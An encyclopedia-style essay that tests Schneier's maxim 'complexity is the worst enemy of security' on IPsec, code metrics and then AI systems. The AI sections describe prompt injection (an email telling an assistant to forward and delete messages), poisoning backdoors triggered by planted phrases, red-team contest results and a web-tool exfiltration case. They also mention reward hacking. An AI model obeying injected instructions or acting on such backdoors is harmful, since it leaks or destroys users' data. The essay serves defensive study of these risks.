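# Schneier's maxim "complexity is the worst enemy of security" applied to AI systems

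## The 1999 argument and how it was tested

The computer security maxim "complexity is the worst enemy of security" means that a complex system is less secure than a simple one because it contains more weaknesses and is harder to analyse. Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer and security writer, made the case for it in 1999, with operating systems, office programs and the young commercial internet in mind. Whether it holds for AI systems depends a good deal on what "complexity" means, and the word had already proved hard to define before anyone applied it to AI.

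*A Plea for Simplicity* (Schneier, 1999), a short column for the magazine *Information Security*, began with a list of things that might soon be everywhere, including smart cards, video, internet commerce and, near the end, "agents everywhere, AI everywhere". Schneier wrote that the result would be complex however the forecasts turned out. In 1999, an agent was a program that acted on a user's behalf. Today the word usually refers to a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions and reading their results. It acts through tools, which are programs or services it can call, such as a mailbox, a browser or a database. A language model is a neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted in training, not from rules someone wrote) trained to continue text, and it can also follow instructions written in that text.

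A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids. The attack surface is every point where an outsider can supply input to a system or act on it. The trusted part, which engineers call the trusted computing base, is the set of components that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. On a banking website, the login form belongs to the attack surface, and the code that checks the password belongs to the trusted part. The code that draws the bank's logo should belong to neither, though on a badly built site it may. The principle of keeping security mechanisms small is much older than Schneier's column. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed "economy of mechanism", a design as simple and small as possible, among their principles.

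The column's main argument is about testing. A tester can check that a word processor prints, but security concerns what a product prevents, and nobody can test for everything that should not happen. Schneier wrote that no amount of beta testing can ever uncover a security flaw. Read literally, this is wrong, since users do find security flaws by accident, but it is hard to dispute that a clean test run reveals little about inputs no tester thought of. The alternative is expert analysis, which is slow and expensive, and he complained that almost no one bothers with it. Buyers wanted features, and vendors faced no liability for insecure software. He thought the industry could either accept ever more features and ever less security, or slow down and simplify.

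### Five reasons and some arithmetic

Schneier (2000) spelled the argument out the following March in "Software Complexity and Security", an essay in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*. He gave five reasons.

- More complex software has more bugs, and some percentage of bugs affects security.
- Engineers can only build a complex system out of modules, and security often fails where two modules meet.
- There is more to test.
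- The system is harder to understand, because nobody can keep all of it in their head.
- It is harder to analyse, because the specification, the design, the implementation and the way people use the thing all bear on the analysis.

Schneier's example for module boundaries was the macro virus. Engineers had known for years that mail servers had to be secure, but once documents began to carry small programs, Word and Excel had to be secure as well. The items on his list about testing, understanding and analysis overlap a good deal. Taken together, the items on the list mean that more complex systems have more flaws and that those flaws are harder to find.

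This is worse for security than for ordinary reliability because an attacker needs only one way in, whereas a program with a hundred minor bugs may still be usable. As an illustration, if each component of a system independently has a 1% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, a system of 100 components has about a 37% chance of containing none, and a system of 300 has about a 5% chance.

Schneier's own arithmetic concerns a system with *n* settings, each with two choices. Any two settings might interact in a way that nobody intended. Each setting pairs with *n* − 1 others, and halving removes the double count, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Each setting also doubles the number of possible configurations, so there are 2^*n* in all.

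| Two-way settings | Pairs of settings | Possible configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 435 | 1,073,741,824 |

Going from 10 settings to 30 multiplies the number of pairs by nearly ten and the number of configurations by about a million, to roughly a billion. Any configuration might contain a weakness, and no one can check a billion of them by hand.

The sums count places where a flaw could be, though, not actual flaws. Checking pairs is also easier than the table suggests, because a single configuration of ten settings exercises all 45 pairs at once, each in one of its four combinations. Schneier wrote that the number of errors grows much faster than the complexity, but the essay has no data to show that many possible interactions lead to many actual weaknesses.

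### A standard with too many options

The arithmetic and a fair amount of the essay's wording came from a review of IPsec, a standard for encrypting and authenticating internet traffic packet by packet. Schneier and Niels Ferguson, both of the security firm Counterpane, reviewed it in February 1999. The US National Security Agency had asked for the review, according to O'Reilly's *Report on IPSec*, a chapter in a technical guide to the standard.

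In *A Cryptographic Evaluation of IPsec*, Ferguson and Schneier mainly objected that IPsec offered too many ways to do the same thing. It has two protocols. AH authenticates a packet, so the receiver can check that it came from someone holding the right key and that nobody altered it. ESP can encrypt, authenticate or do both. Each protocol works in two modes. Transport mode protects the packet's contents and keeps its original header, while tunnel mode wraps the whole packet inside a new one. Two machines that need only authentication therefore have four ways to get it, and Ferguson and Schneier saw only minor differences between them. They recommended dropping transport mode and then AH, which they thought would serve no purpose without transport mode. They also recommended making ESP authenticate every packet, leaving only encryption optional.

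The reviewers concluded that IPsec was "too complex to be secure", but they also called it probably the best protocol of its kind available. Similar protocols they had reviewed, including PPTP, fell further short of being secure. So even by their own account, complexity was not the only thing that determined how secure a protocol was. They also admitted that plenty of simple systems fail badly. They answered that simple failures are simple to avoid and often simple to fix, if people apply what they already know, whereas nobody really knows how to handle complexity.

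Stephen Kent, who had co-written the standard's architecture document, answered a draft of the report point by point. His general objection was that a protocol is "too" complex only if a simpler one would meet the same requirements, so a critic should state the requirements and then produce the simpler protocol. He argued that the options served different needs. A gateway between two networks needs tunnel mode. AH lets a gateway at the edge of a network control what leaves the network without being able to read the traffic. ESP's authentication field adds 12 bytes, which is a lot for the tiny packets of a wireless voice call and pointless if the application already checks its own data. When the reviewers suggested adding a very short extra check so that receivers could discard fake packets quickly, Kent pointed out that this would add complexity.

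Kent conceded some points. He agreed that one option, which let programs choose a mode for each packet, was unnecessary, and he attributed it to the committee process. He later wrote *Security Architecture for IP* (Kent and Seo, 2005) with Karen Seo to replace the architecture document, so he was in charge of revising the options he had defended.

Other engineers agreed with the complaint but not always with the remedy. Perlman and Kaufman, in *Key Exchange in IPSec*, reported the same criticism that the standard allowed too many ways of doing essentially the same thing, and suggested improvements to the part that negotiates keys. Krywaniuk (2001), in *Security Properties of the IPsec Protocol Suite*, a draft for the working group that maintained the standard, agreed that IPsec lacked clear goals and showed signs of design by committee. But Krywaniuk thought it wrong to redesign a protocol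 before people understood the existing one, and used Schneier's fourth reason to argue against hasty simplification, observing that nobody could become an IPsec expert just by reading the specifications.

Later attacks came close to testing one part of the dispute. The standards still required support for encryption without authentication, and users still chose it despite the standards' warnings. In 2006 Paterson and Yau broke such configurations in Linux. Their attacks worked even where a higher-level protocol was checking the data, though Kent had given such checks as one of his reasons for keeping the option. In *Attacking the IPsec Standards in Encryption-only Configurations*, Degabriele and Paterson (2007) went further and broke every implementation that followed the standards when it was set to encrypt only, so removing that option would have been right.

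The reviewers' advice on the order of operations fared worse. IPsec's ESP encrypts first and then authenticates the result, and they wanted the reverse. Degabriele's *On the (In)Security of IPsec in MAC-then-Encrypt Configurations* describes attacks that recover the original text from every IPsec configuration that authenticates before encrypting. These attacks target combinations that IPsec already allowed, not the cleaner redesign Ferguson and Schneier had in mind. Still, two careful cryptographers with a strong preference for simplicity chose the order that proved fragile in practice, and they could not have foreseen this by counting options.

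### Do modules help or hurt?

Ferguson and Schneier say in the IPsec report that real systems are not quite as bad as the formula suggests, because many options are unrelated. The *Crypto-Gram* essay omits this qualification. If a clean interface separates two modules and hides each one's options from the other, the options cannot interact. Ferguson and Schneier add that good modules can dramatically reduce a system's effective complexity without removing features. A year later, Schneier listed modularity among the reasons complex systems are insecure.

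If 30 settings are split into three modules of ten, and no setting in one module affects another, an analyst has 3 × 45 = 135 pairs to check instead of 435, and 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 configurations instead of about a billion. If one setting also affects a neighbouring module, the configurations to check in that module double, from 1,024 to 2,048. Each additional outside setting doubles them again, and ten bring the number to about a million. The report describes modules that are isolated from each other and the essay describes modules that aren't, so both can be right. The report acknowledges that most actual systems still have dependencies between modules.

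IPsec's Authentication Header (AH) was hard to review in isolation. AH authenticates fields in the packet's outer header, which Ferguson and Schneier assigned to the layer below. Some of those fields change in transit and AH must skip them, so it depends on the details of the header formats, and a new kind of field could cause problems later. Kent replied that the layering was ugly but not as bad as they claimed, and that the specification explained how to treat new fields. Either way, anyone reviewing AH also had to understand the header formats. A count of modules would miss this dependence. A more important measure is how much a reviewer must know about the rest of the system to check one part, but that is hard to quantify.

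### Counting flaws in code

Lines of code are the easiest part of complexity to count. Schneier noted in his essay that Windows had grown from 3 million lines in version 3.1 to between 35 and 60 million in Windows 2000, and he predicted that Windows 2000 would have more security bugs than Windows NT 4.0 and Windows 98 combined. Those two had 16.5 and 18 million lines, or 34.5 million together, so the prediction would hold if the number of bugs per line stayed constant. Colin Percival, a programmer who writes on security, started from the same point in *Complexity is insecurity* (2009). He wrote that complexity is largely subjective, that code size is its most obvious ingredient, and that more code means more bugs if the rate of bugs per line is fixed.

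Schneier's stronger claim, made in 1999, was that security problems grow faster than the system does. That would require the number of flaws per line to rise as code becomes more complex. The claim is hard to test, partly because known vulnerabilities are rare. When researchers looked for a pattern in Windows Vista, which had more than 40 million lines of code, the US National Vulnerability Database held only 66 advisories for it.

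Shin and Williams (2008), in *Is complexity really the enemy of software security?*, tested the maxim on Mozilla's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs embedded in web pages. They took nine standard measures of code complexity, such as the number of branching paths through a function and how deeply its conditions nest, and measured how closely each one correlated with security problems. The highest correlation was 0.30. If this is an ordinary linear correlation, it accounts for about 9% of the variation (0.30 squared). They suggested that the field might need new measures for the kind of complexity that leads to security problems. In a companion paper on the same engine, Shin and Williams (2008) used the measures to predict which code was vulnerable. The predictions raised few false alarms but missed many vulnerabilities.

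A larger study, *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics as Indicators of Software Vulnerabilities* (Shin, Meneely and colleagues, 2011), seemed to support the maxim more strongly. It examined the Firefox browser and Red Hat's version of the Linux kernel, each over two million lines long. The researchers called a file vulnerable if developers had fixed a vulnerability in it after release, and neutral if nobody had found one. Of 28 measures, 24 separated vulnerable from neutral files in both projects. A model that combined the measures identified over 80% of the known vulnerable files and wrongly flagged under 25% of the neutral ones.

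Only some of those 28 measures concern complexity. The others record how often a file had changed, how many people had worked on it, and in what pattern. Because fewer than 1.4% of the files were vulnerable, the headline figures make the model look more useful than it is. If 140 of 10,000 files were vulnerable, a model that flagged 80% of the vulnerable files and 25% of the rest would flag 112 vulnerable files and 2,465 harmless ones, so about one flagged file in 23 would be vulnerable. That may still be useful if the alternative is picking files at random.

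Compared with random selection, the model cut the number of files to inspect by more than 71% but the number of lines by only a little over 28%, so the flagged files were about two and a half times as long as the average file. A longer file has more lines that could contain a bug. It also has more branches and functions, and more people have probably edited it. Measures of complexity can therefore rise with vulnerabilities even if every line in the project is equally risky, and whole-file comparisons of this kind can't separate that effect from the one Schneier claimed.

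Later work has found much the same. Jamshidiyan Tehrani (2024), in *Assessing Vulnerability in Smart Contracts*, tested 21 complexity measures on smart contracts, small programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. Each measure correlated only weakly with vulnerability, but together they separated vulnerable from neutral contracts well. Vulnerable contracts scored higher on average on all but three measures. Many of the measures were redundant, and Jamshidiyan Tehrani calls complexity an indicator of vulnerability rather than a direct cause. The paper also cites Shin and Williams's 2008 study as evidence that complexity is indeed the enemy of security. That is a generous reading of a correlation of 0.30, and the maxim seems popular enough that weak results are counted as support for it.

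### Parts and connections

If counting lines and branches mostly measures size, one response is to measure the connections. In *Complexity: Friend or Foe of Information Systems?*, Hüseyin Tanriverdi, who studies information systems at the University of Texas, distinguishes complicated systems from complex ones. A complicated system, such as an aircraft engine, has many parts that connect in structured, well-understood ways. In a complex system, the parts interact ad hoc, so a small change can set off a large and unforeseen one. Structured interactions follow a defined and controlled path, as when a hospital sends patient records through one standard channel. If its staff instead work out a new way to share files each time another hospital asks, the interactions are ad hoc.

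Tanriverdi and two co-authors tested the idea on 445 American multihospital systems, groups of hospitals under common ownership, from 2009 to 2017. They looked at how varied and interlinked each group's medical services, computer systems and governance were, and compared this with its record of data breaches. Some groups had installed a shared data platform, which gathers records from every hospital and shares them in a standard form. These groups had fewer breaches, even though the platform increased the number of components by adding software and dependencies. The platform had replaced many improvised exchanges with one controlled route.

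This is the best evidence so far that the kind of complexity matters in practice. In the study, however, complicatedness itself was the main contributor to breaches, and ad hoc interactions made its effect worse. Having many parts therefore still raised the risk of breaches, even when the parts connected in an orderly way. Tanriverdi's popular account differs, attributing breaches to uncontrolled interactions rather than to having too much technology. The data are also observational. A hospital group that can plan, pay for and finish a shared platform may be better run in other respects, and statistical controls can reduce that concern but not rule it out. The hospitals must also trust the platform itself, and a flaw in it could expose all their records at once, while an improvised exchange between two hospitals puts fewer records at risk.

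The study appeared in March 2025 alongside another in which Liang and colleagues asked the same question about mergers and acquisitions, where companies take on systems that other people designed. Schneier and Vance (2025) comment on both articles in *Complexity Is the Worst Enemy of Security*. They restate the principle much as it stood in 1999, that complex systems are both easier to attack and harder to secure than simpler ones. They treat the articles as applications of it to whole organisations, a subject they think information systems researchers are especially well placed to study. The hospital result fits the principle only if "simpler" can describe a system with more software in it than before.

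## Large neural networks: which parts of the argument carry over

Several security writers have applied the maxim to AI, or used the older principle of economy of mechanism instead. O'Reilly's *Security for Machine Learning*, a chapter in a book on high-risk applications, quotes Schneier and concludes that "unduly complex machine learning systems are innately insecure". The word "unduly" raises the question Stephen Kent asked the critics of IPsec: what simpler system would do the same job? The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (2020) includes "Keep It Simple" in its ten security principles but concedes that machine learning seems to defy it. Engineers often have a poor grasp of the mathematics, and they cannot vet the huge amounts of data. The institute recommends putting security controls around a complicated model, but admits that the controls also add complexity.

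*Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models* (Debar, Laskov and colleagues, 2024), the report of an expert workshop, gives the fullest statement of the argument for language models. It reports that complexity dominated the group's discussions, and it invokes Saltzer and Schroeder's economy of mechanism. The experts found complexity in the network's architecture, the training data and process, the supply chain, the ways companies deploy models, and the users' input. Michał Woźniak argues more bluntly, in *AI will compromise your cybersecurity posture*, that leaks and outages follow when organisations hurriedly adopt immensely complex systems they barely understand. However, much of Woźniak's evidence concerns haste and careless integration, which would cause trouble with simpler products too.

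Schneier makes a different argument. In three essays on attacks against AI, from 2020, 2024 and 2026, he never applies the maxim to models by name. *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (Schneier, 2020) plays down the model's complexity because all of it "still runs in software". Researchers had made a plastic turtle that an image classifier labelled a gun, but Schneier noted that it would be easier to break into the computer and swap the two labels. He expected most attacks to go through ordinary software, much as attackers usually get around encryption instead of breaking it. In 2024 he wrote about a weakness that an attacker can exploit just by sending the model text.

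### One channel for data and commands

*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, May 2024) compares language models with the American telephone network of the 1960s. Playing a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone gave the caller free calls, and a toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce that tone. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but voices and commands to the switch still travelled along the same line. A new signalling system, which became standard in the 1980s, fixed the problem by putting the commands on a separate channel, so whistling into the phone no longer worked.

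A language model also receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When someone asks an email assistant to summarise an inbox, the software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the emails into one sequence, and the model continues it. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give some parts priority over others. But the model distinguishes the parts only because of this training, and no separate mechanism prevents it from treating text in an email as an instruction.

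In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that the model will read, and the model treats the text as an instruction. In Schneier's example, an email contains instructions to forward the user's most interesting messages to a stranger and then delete them, and the assistant does so. The harm is greater when the model can act through tools.

Databases once had a similar problem, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers can now send the command and the data separately, so that the database never executes the data. Woźniak points out that language models have no equivalent, which leaves developers trying to filter ordinary language by its meaning. (Designers can still separate trusted from untrusted text outside the model.)

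In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (January 2026), Schneier and Raghavan called prompt injection unsolvable in one passage. In another, they wrote that nobody knows whether a model could be immune to it while trusted commands and untrusted inputs share a channel. The two remarks are easiest to reconcile if the first is about today's models and the second is about future ones.

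A shared channel is a security flaw separate from complexity. The telephone network was insecure because it carried voice and control signals on one channel, and separating them made the network more complicated. Small language models, like large ones, read instructions and the material they process as one sequence, so shrinking a model would not remove the flaw.

The generality of the model's job does seem to matter. Debar and colleagues doubt that a model can interpret whatever text a user supplies and still resist manipulation through that text. Schneier suggests that a narrow vision model that reads number plates might suit a traffic camera better than a general model that can also follow instructions on a sign. This suggestion is close to the maxim in practice, but it simplifies the task and has little to do with the number of parts.

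### The five reasons, applied to a model

Schneier's 1999 reasoning began with bugs, and that part applies poorly to large neural networks. The program that runs a language model can be short. Andrej Karpathy's llama2.c, released in 2023, does it in about 700 lines. The model's behaviour comes almost entirely from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the same 700 lines could run a harmless model or a sabotaged one. The measures that Shin and colleagues applied to Firefox and Linux would therefore provide very little information about a model. Commercial services surround the model with far more code, which has the usual kinds of bugs. But when the fault is in the parameters, no engineer can find the bad line and correct it. The developer can train the model further and then test whether the unwanted behaviour has gone.

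The point about modules carries over in a changed form. Dividing a system into modules spares an analyst most of the checking only if the modules are isolated from one another. A neural network has layers, but nobody designed boundaries inside it to keep one function from affecting another. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning describes one result of this missing isolation. An engineer can lock away confidential training data once training ends, but the model has absorbed some of the data and may reveal it in answer to carefully chosen questions. The usual remedy, giving each component only the access it needs, does not apply inside the network.

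The argument about testing carries over almost unchanged. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^10 = 10^50 possible ten-token inputs. A computer that had tested a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered only about 4 × 10^26. Most of these inputs are gibberish, but attackers can use those too.

A large number of possible inputs does not by itself make a system untestable, however. A box for passwords of 26 ordinary keyboard characters also allows more than 10^50 inputs. But a programmer can read the code and see that it treats every wrong password the same way, so a few tests can stand for all of them. For a large network, nobody knows how to sort the inputs into groups that the model will certainly treat alike. A tester could therefore miss a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger,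 because the model behaves normally without it.

Such tests might be unnecessary if someone understood the network well enough. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network computes from its parameters and internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced some of the steps behind particular answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model chose a rhyming word before writing the line that led up to it. The researchers got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is progress on a system nobody designed by hand, but each trace explains only one response to one prompt, and a security claim has to cover prompts that nobody has tried.

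Analysis is also harder because a language model has no complete specification of what it should do with every input, whereas Ferguson and Schneier could compare IPsec with its specification. Debar and colleagues add that nobody can inspect the training data at scale, that some developers keep their architectures secret, and that a company adapting a model may not know who trained it earlier or on what. A reviewer also cannot foresee every use, because the same model may help a child with homework and a hospital with its records. Of Schneier's five reasons, those about testing, understanding and analysis apply most strongly to models. They give reason to doubt claims that a model is secure, but they do not show that larger models contain more flaws.

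### Are bigger models less secure?

The crudest way to apply the maxim would be to measure complexity by the number of parameters. Experiments on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a model's training data, test this fairly directly, because researchers can train models of several sizes and attack them all in the same way.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained larger models on more text, normally about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

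An attacker could poison models of every size tested with 250 documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a bigger training set gives an attacker more places to plant the same number of documents. The attack surface is therefore larger, but poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model took about as many documents as poisoning the one with 600 million. The experiment did not establish whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

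Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive later clean training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same amount of text, 100 billion tokens, and poisoned up to 0.1% of it. They then gave all three the same clean training as agents. This isolates the effect of parameter count better than the 2025 experiment, where the amount of text grew with the model. They gave each model 32 tries at every test prompt and counted a success if it issued the attacker's command at least once. In the most effective version of the attack, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. A different kind of trigger was much less effective, at 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%, but its success rate also rose with model size.

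The evidence for counting parameters is mixed, because *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend for a subtler kind of poisoning. Its experiments used comments planted in public discussions to make models favour one name over another. After further training to follow instructions, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept under 15%. Perhaps clean training corrects a general preference more readily than a response to a rare trigger, though neither experiment was designed to test this. All of these models are small by current standards, so trends among them may not hold for the models people use.

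Contests to attack commercial models test larger systems, but with less control over how those systems differ. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make agents built on 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces and services. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. The organisers then tried 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models. Most of the agents broke nearly every rule under test within 10 to 100 attempts.

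The organisers found only a limited relationship between robustness and a model's size or capability. More capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack, which is the reverse of what the maxim would predict if parameter count measured complexity, but there were large exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o, without a matching difference in security. The evidence on size is limited because developers often don't publish parameter counts. Letting a model reason for longer improved robustness marginally for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and hardly at all for o3-mini.

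How the attack arrived made a bigger difference. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, against 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The comparison is rough because the two groups of attacks did not cover exactly the same rules, but it still fits the shared-channel argument.

A later contest focused on hidden instructions and also required the agent's final reply to hide the attack from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and capability again correlated only weakly with robustness. The organisers treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because participants could see the whole conversation before writing an attack, which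 real attackers usually cannot do.

A seventeenfold gap between leading models suggests that developers' choices matter much more than size. But even a 0.5% success rate is not very reassuring, because if attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 of them would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Those models are no longer the newest. Gray Swan, the company behind the contest, was still running new rounds in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection.

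### Complexity without an attacker

All this evidence involves someone trying to make a model misbehave. The maxim depends on there being an attacker, because a rare flaw becomes serious when someone is searching for it. But much of the worry about advanced AI concerns misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and there may be no outside attacker.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) that AI safety needs the habits of good security engineers. In one of his examples, a cautious engineer encrypts a file of passwords in case someone steals it, and must then assume that nobody will steal the key. A better engineer stores only a scrambled form of each password that is hard to reverse, so there is no key to protect. Yudkowsky wanted arguments for safety to rest on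 as few assumptions as possible. If each assumption independently has a 95% chance of being true, an argument with three assumptions has about an 86% chance that all of them hold, and an argument with ten has about a 60% chance. This calculation applies whether or not anyone is attacking the system. Yudkowsky's approach also requires simplicity in the argument for trusting a system rather than in the system itself, and there could in principle be a short argument for trusting a very large network.

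Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, disputed the comparison in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), a reply to a later interview. Pope argued that machine learning is unlike computer security because networks keep working after changes that would break most engineered systems. Swapping neighbouring layers of a language model does little harm to its performance, whereas swapping two parts of a computer would normally stop it working. Pope also thought the security mindset would be a terrible way to raise a child with good values.

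The swapped layers are good evidence that not everything in a complex network is fragile. They are weaker evidence about security because they concern average performance. The poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained did as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks but would still run an attacker's command. Without an attacker, average performance matters more and Pope's argument is stronger, but rare failures remain. A fault that appears once in ten million conversations will appear about a hundred times in a billion, and whether that is tolerable depends on what the model can do when it fails. Pope and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether an attacker is absent. Yudkowsky worries that a sufficiently capable system searching for ways to reach its goal would find gaps in its restrictions much as an intruder would.

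In *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox*, Schneier (2022) linked the maxim to human extinction. He wrote that the advantage that complexity gives attackers becomes catastrophic as the effects of an attack grow, and he feared that a small group could one day destroy the species. His examples were biotechnology, nanotechnology, climate change and perhaps cyberattack, but not AI.

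## Agents, tools and software built around language models

A chatbot that only produces text can mislead its reader, but it can't delete a file. Developers have now connected language models to mailboxes, browsers and command lines, where an agent may take many steps without human approval. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025) apply a version of the maxim to agents in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, arguing that each added capability enlarges the attack surface. They recommend ordinary algorithms for tasks that don't need a model, because fewer model calls give an attacker fewer openings.

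Many agents attach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in late 2024. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The host is the application a person uses, such as a code editor. It connects to servers, small programs that each offer some tools. Every tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs it accepts. The host passes these descriptions to the model along with the user's request. If the model picks a tool, the host sends the call to the right server, the server runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model, which may then pick another.

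Connecting 10 applications to 50 services one by one would take 500 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each service needs only one, for a total of 60. In that respect MCP resembles the shared data platform in the hospital study. But MCP mainly standardises the form of a call. The model decides case by case which tools to use and what to pass from one to the next, so the interactions that matter most for security are still ad hoc. Zhao and colleagues blame two omissions: nothing stops text fetched by one tool from influencing how the model uses another, and nothing limits the agent to the access its current task requires.

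The set of available tools also changes quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites an estimate of more than 21,000 MCP-related addresses on the internet in May 2026. One scan in July confirmed 464 active servers, and a scan three days later did not find 193 of them. Some may have been only temporarily unreachable, but a security review of an agent that relies on such servers could be out of date within a week.

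### A loop with outsiders in it

Raghavan and Schneier (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, analysed agents with a framework from air combat. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described a fighter pilot's decisions as a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. An agent repeats the same steps, but outsiders write much of what it observes, whereas Boyd's pilots could mostly trust their instruments. The paper lists what can go wrong at each step.

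- **Observe:** The agent takes in web pages, messages or images. These may contain injected instructions, or a sticker that makes a vision system misread what it sees.
- **Orient:** The model interprets this material using its training and its stored context. An attacker may have poisoned the training data months earlier.
- **Decide:** The model chooses what to do. Tampering with its later training can distort the choice, and so can a goal that its developers specified badly.
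- **Act:** The agent calls a tool. It may call the wrong one, or the tool may do something other than what its description says.

The list mixes sabotage with faults that need no attacker, such as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task. Thinking of an agent as a loop is useful because the agent keeps a history, so a bad instruction from one pass can affect all the later ones. Summarising the history may copy the instruction into the summary, and clearing the history also removes context the agent needs.

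Tools can also affect one another, because they usually aren't cleanly separated modules. Their descriptions and results all enter the same sequence of text. If a weather tool's description contains an instruction about email, installing the tool could change how the agent uses the mailbox. Raghavan and Schneier add that a model can check only the form of a tool call. It can check that a database query is well formed, but it can't detect that the tool will send the whole database to a stranger.

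They conclude that an agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure. A fast, smart agent can't verify its inputs. A smart, secure one checks everything, which is slow because in their view an AI can't do the checking. A fast, secure one has to use a model with deliberately limited abilities. The whole argument is one short paragraph, with no data and no definition of "secure". It gives a reason for each pair but doesn't prove that an agent can't be all three. If "secure" means that no attack ever succeeds, even a slow agent may not be secure.

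Some evidence supports a weaker version of the claim. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a benchmark of 97 realistic tasks, such as managing email and online banking, on which defences that made agents less vulnerable also made them worse at completing the tasks. This doesn't show that the defences made agents slower. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues reported supports the claim less. The organisers switched off extended reasoning for most models, including Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest rate of successful attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did reason before acting, had the highest rate. The two models differ in many other ways, so the contest can't isolate the effect of speed, but extra reasoning clearly didn't guarantee security.

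### Three ingredients

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, warns against giving one agent all three of the following: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker can hide instructions in the untrusted content that tell the agent to send out the private data. This kind of theft fails if any of the three is missing. The agent may still be open to other attacks, since someone who only wants to delete files doesn't need a way to send data out.

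Suppose an agent has 20 tools. Five read private data, six bring in outside text, three can send data out, and six do harmless things such as converting units. A dangerous combination needs one tool of each risky kind, so there are 5 × 6 × 3 = 90 of them. Adding a fourth tool that can send data out would raise the number to 5 × 6 × 4 = 120, while adding another harmless tool would leave it at 90.

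Removing the three senders leaves 17 tools and no dangerous combinations. Removing the six harmless tools instead leaves only 14 tools but all 90 dangerous combinations. Someone who chose the agent with fewer tools would therefore choose the more dangerous one, because the risk depends more on what the tools connect than on how many there are.

The multiplication gives some support to Schneier's belief that risks grow faster than the system. Doubling the number of tools of every kind would multiply the combinations by eight, from 90 to 720. But like his pairs of settings, these combinations are places where a leak could happen. An attacker needs only one, so eliminating all 90 would help, but cutting them to 45 might barely make a difference.

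Zhao and colleagues looked for the same three abilities in 12,230 real tools from 1,360 MCP servers. They confirmed that 487 tools bring in outside text, 406 read private data and 190 can send data out. A reviewer who checked the tools one at a time would find only two that do all three and could carry out the whole theft alone. But 472 tools only bring in text, 391 only read private data and 180 only send data out. Taking one of each gives 472 × 391 × 180, or about 33 million, possible dangerous sets of three, though nobody installs all of these tools.

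Real tools can be less neatly separated than the ones in the example. A single mailbox tool may have all three ingredients, because it can read private messages, receive text from strangers and send replies. Splitting it into separate tools for reading and sending would add a tool, but would also let the owner leave out sending.

Finding every way that data can leave is harder, because even loading an image can pass data to whoever runs the web address it comes from. Willison, in posts tagged "lethal-trifecta", describes a case from July 2026. Anthropic had restricted Claude's web tool to addresses that the user had entered or a search had returned, with an exception for links inside pages the tool had already fetched. A researcher used the exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by removing the exception, which is the kind of simplification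 Schneier recommended.

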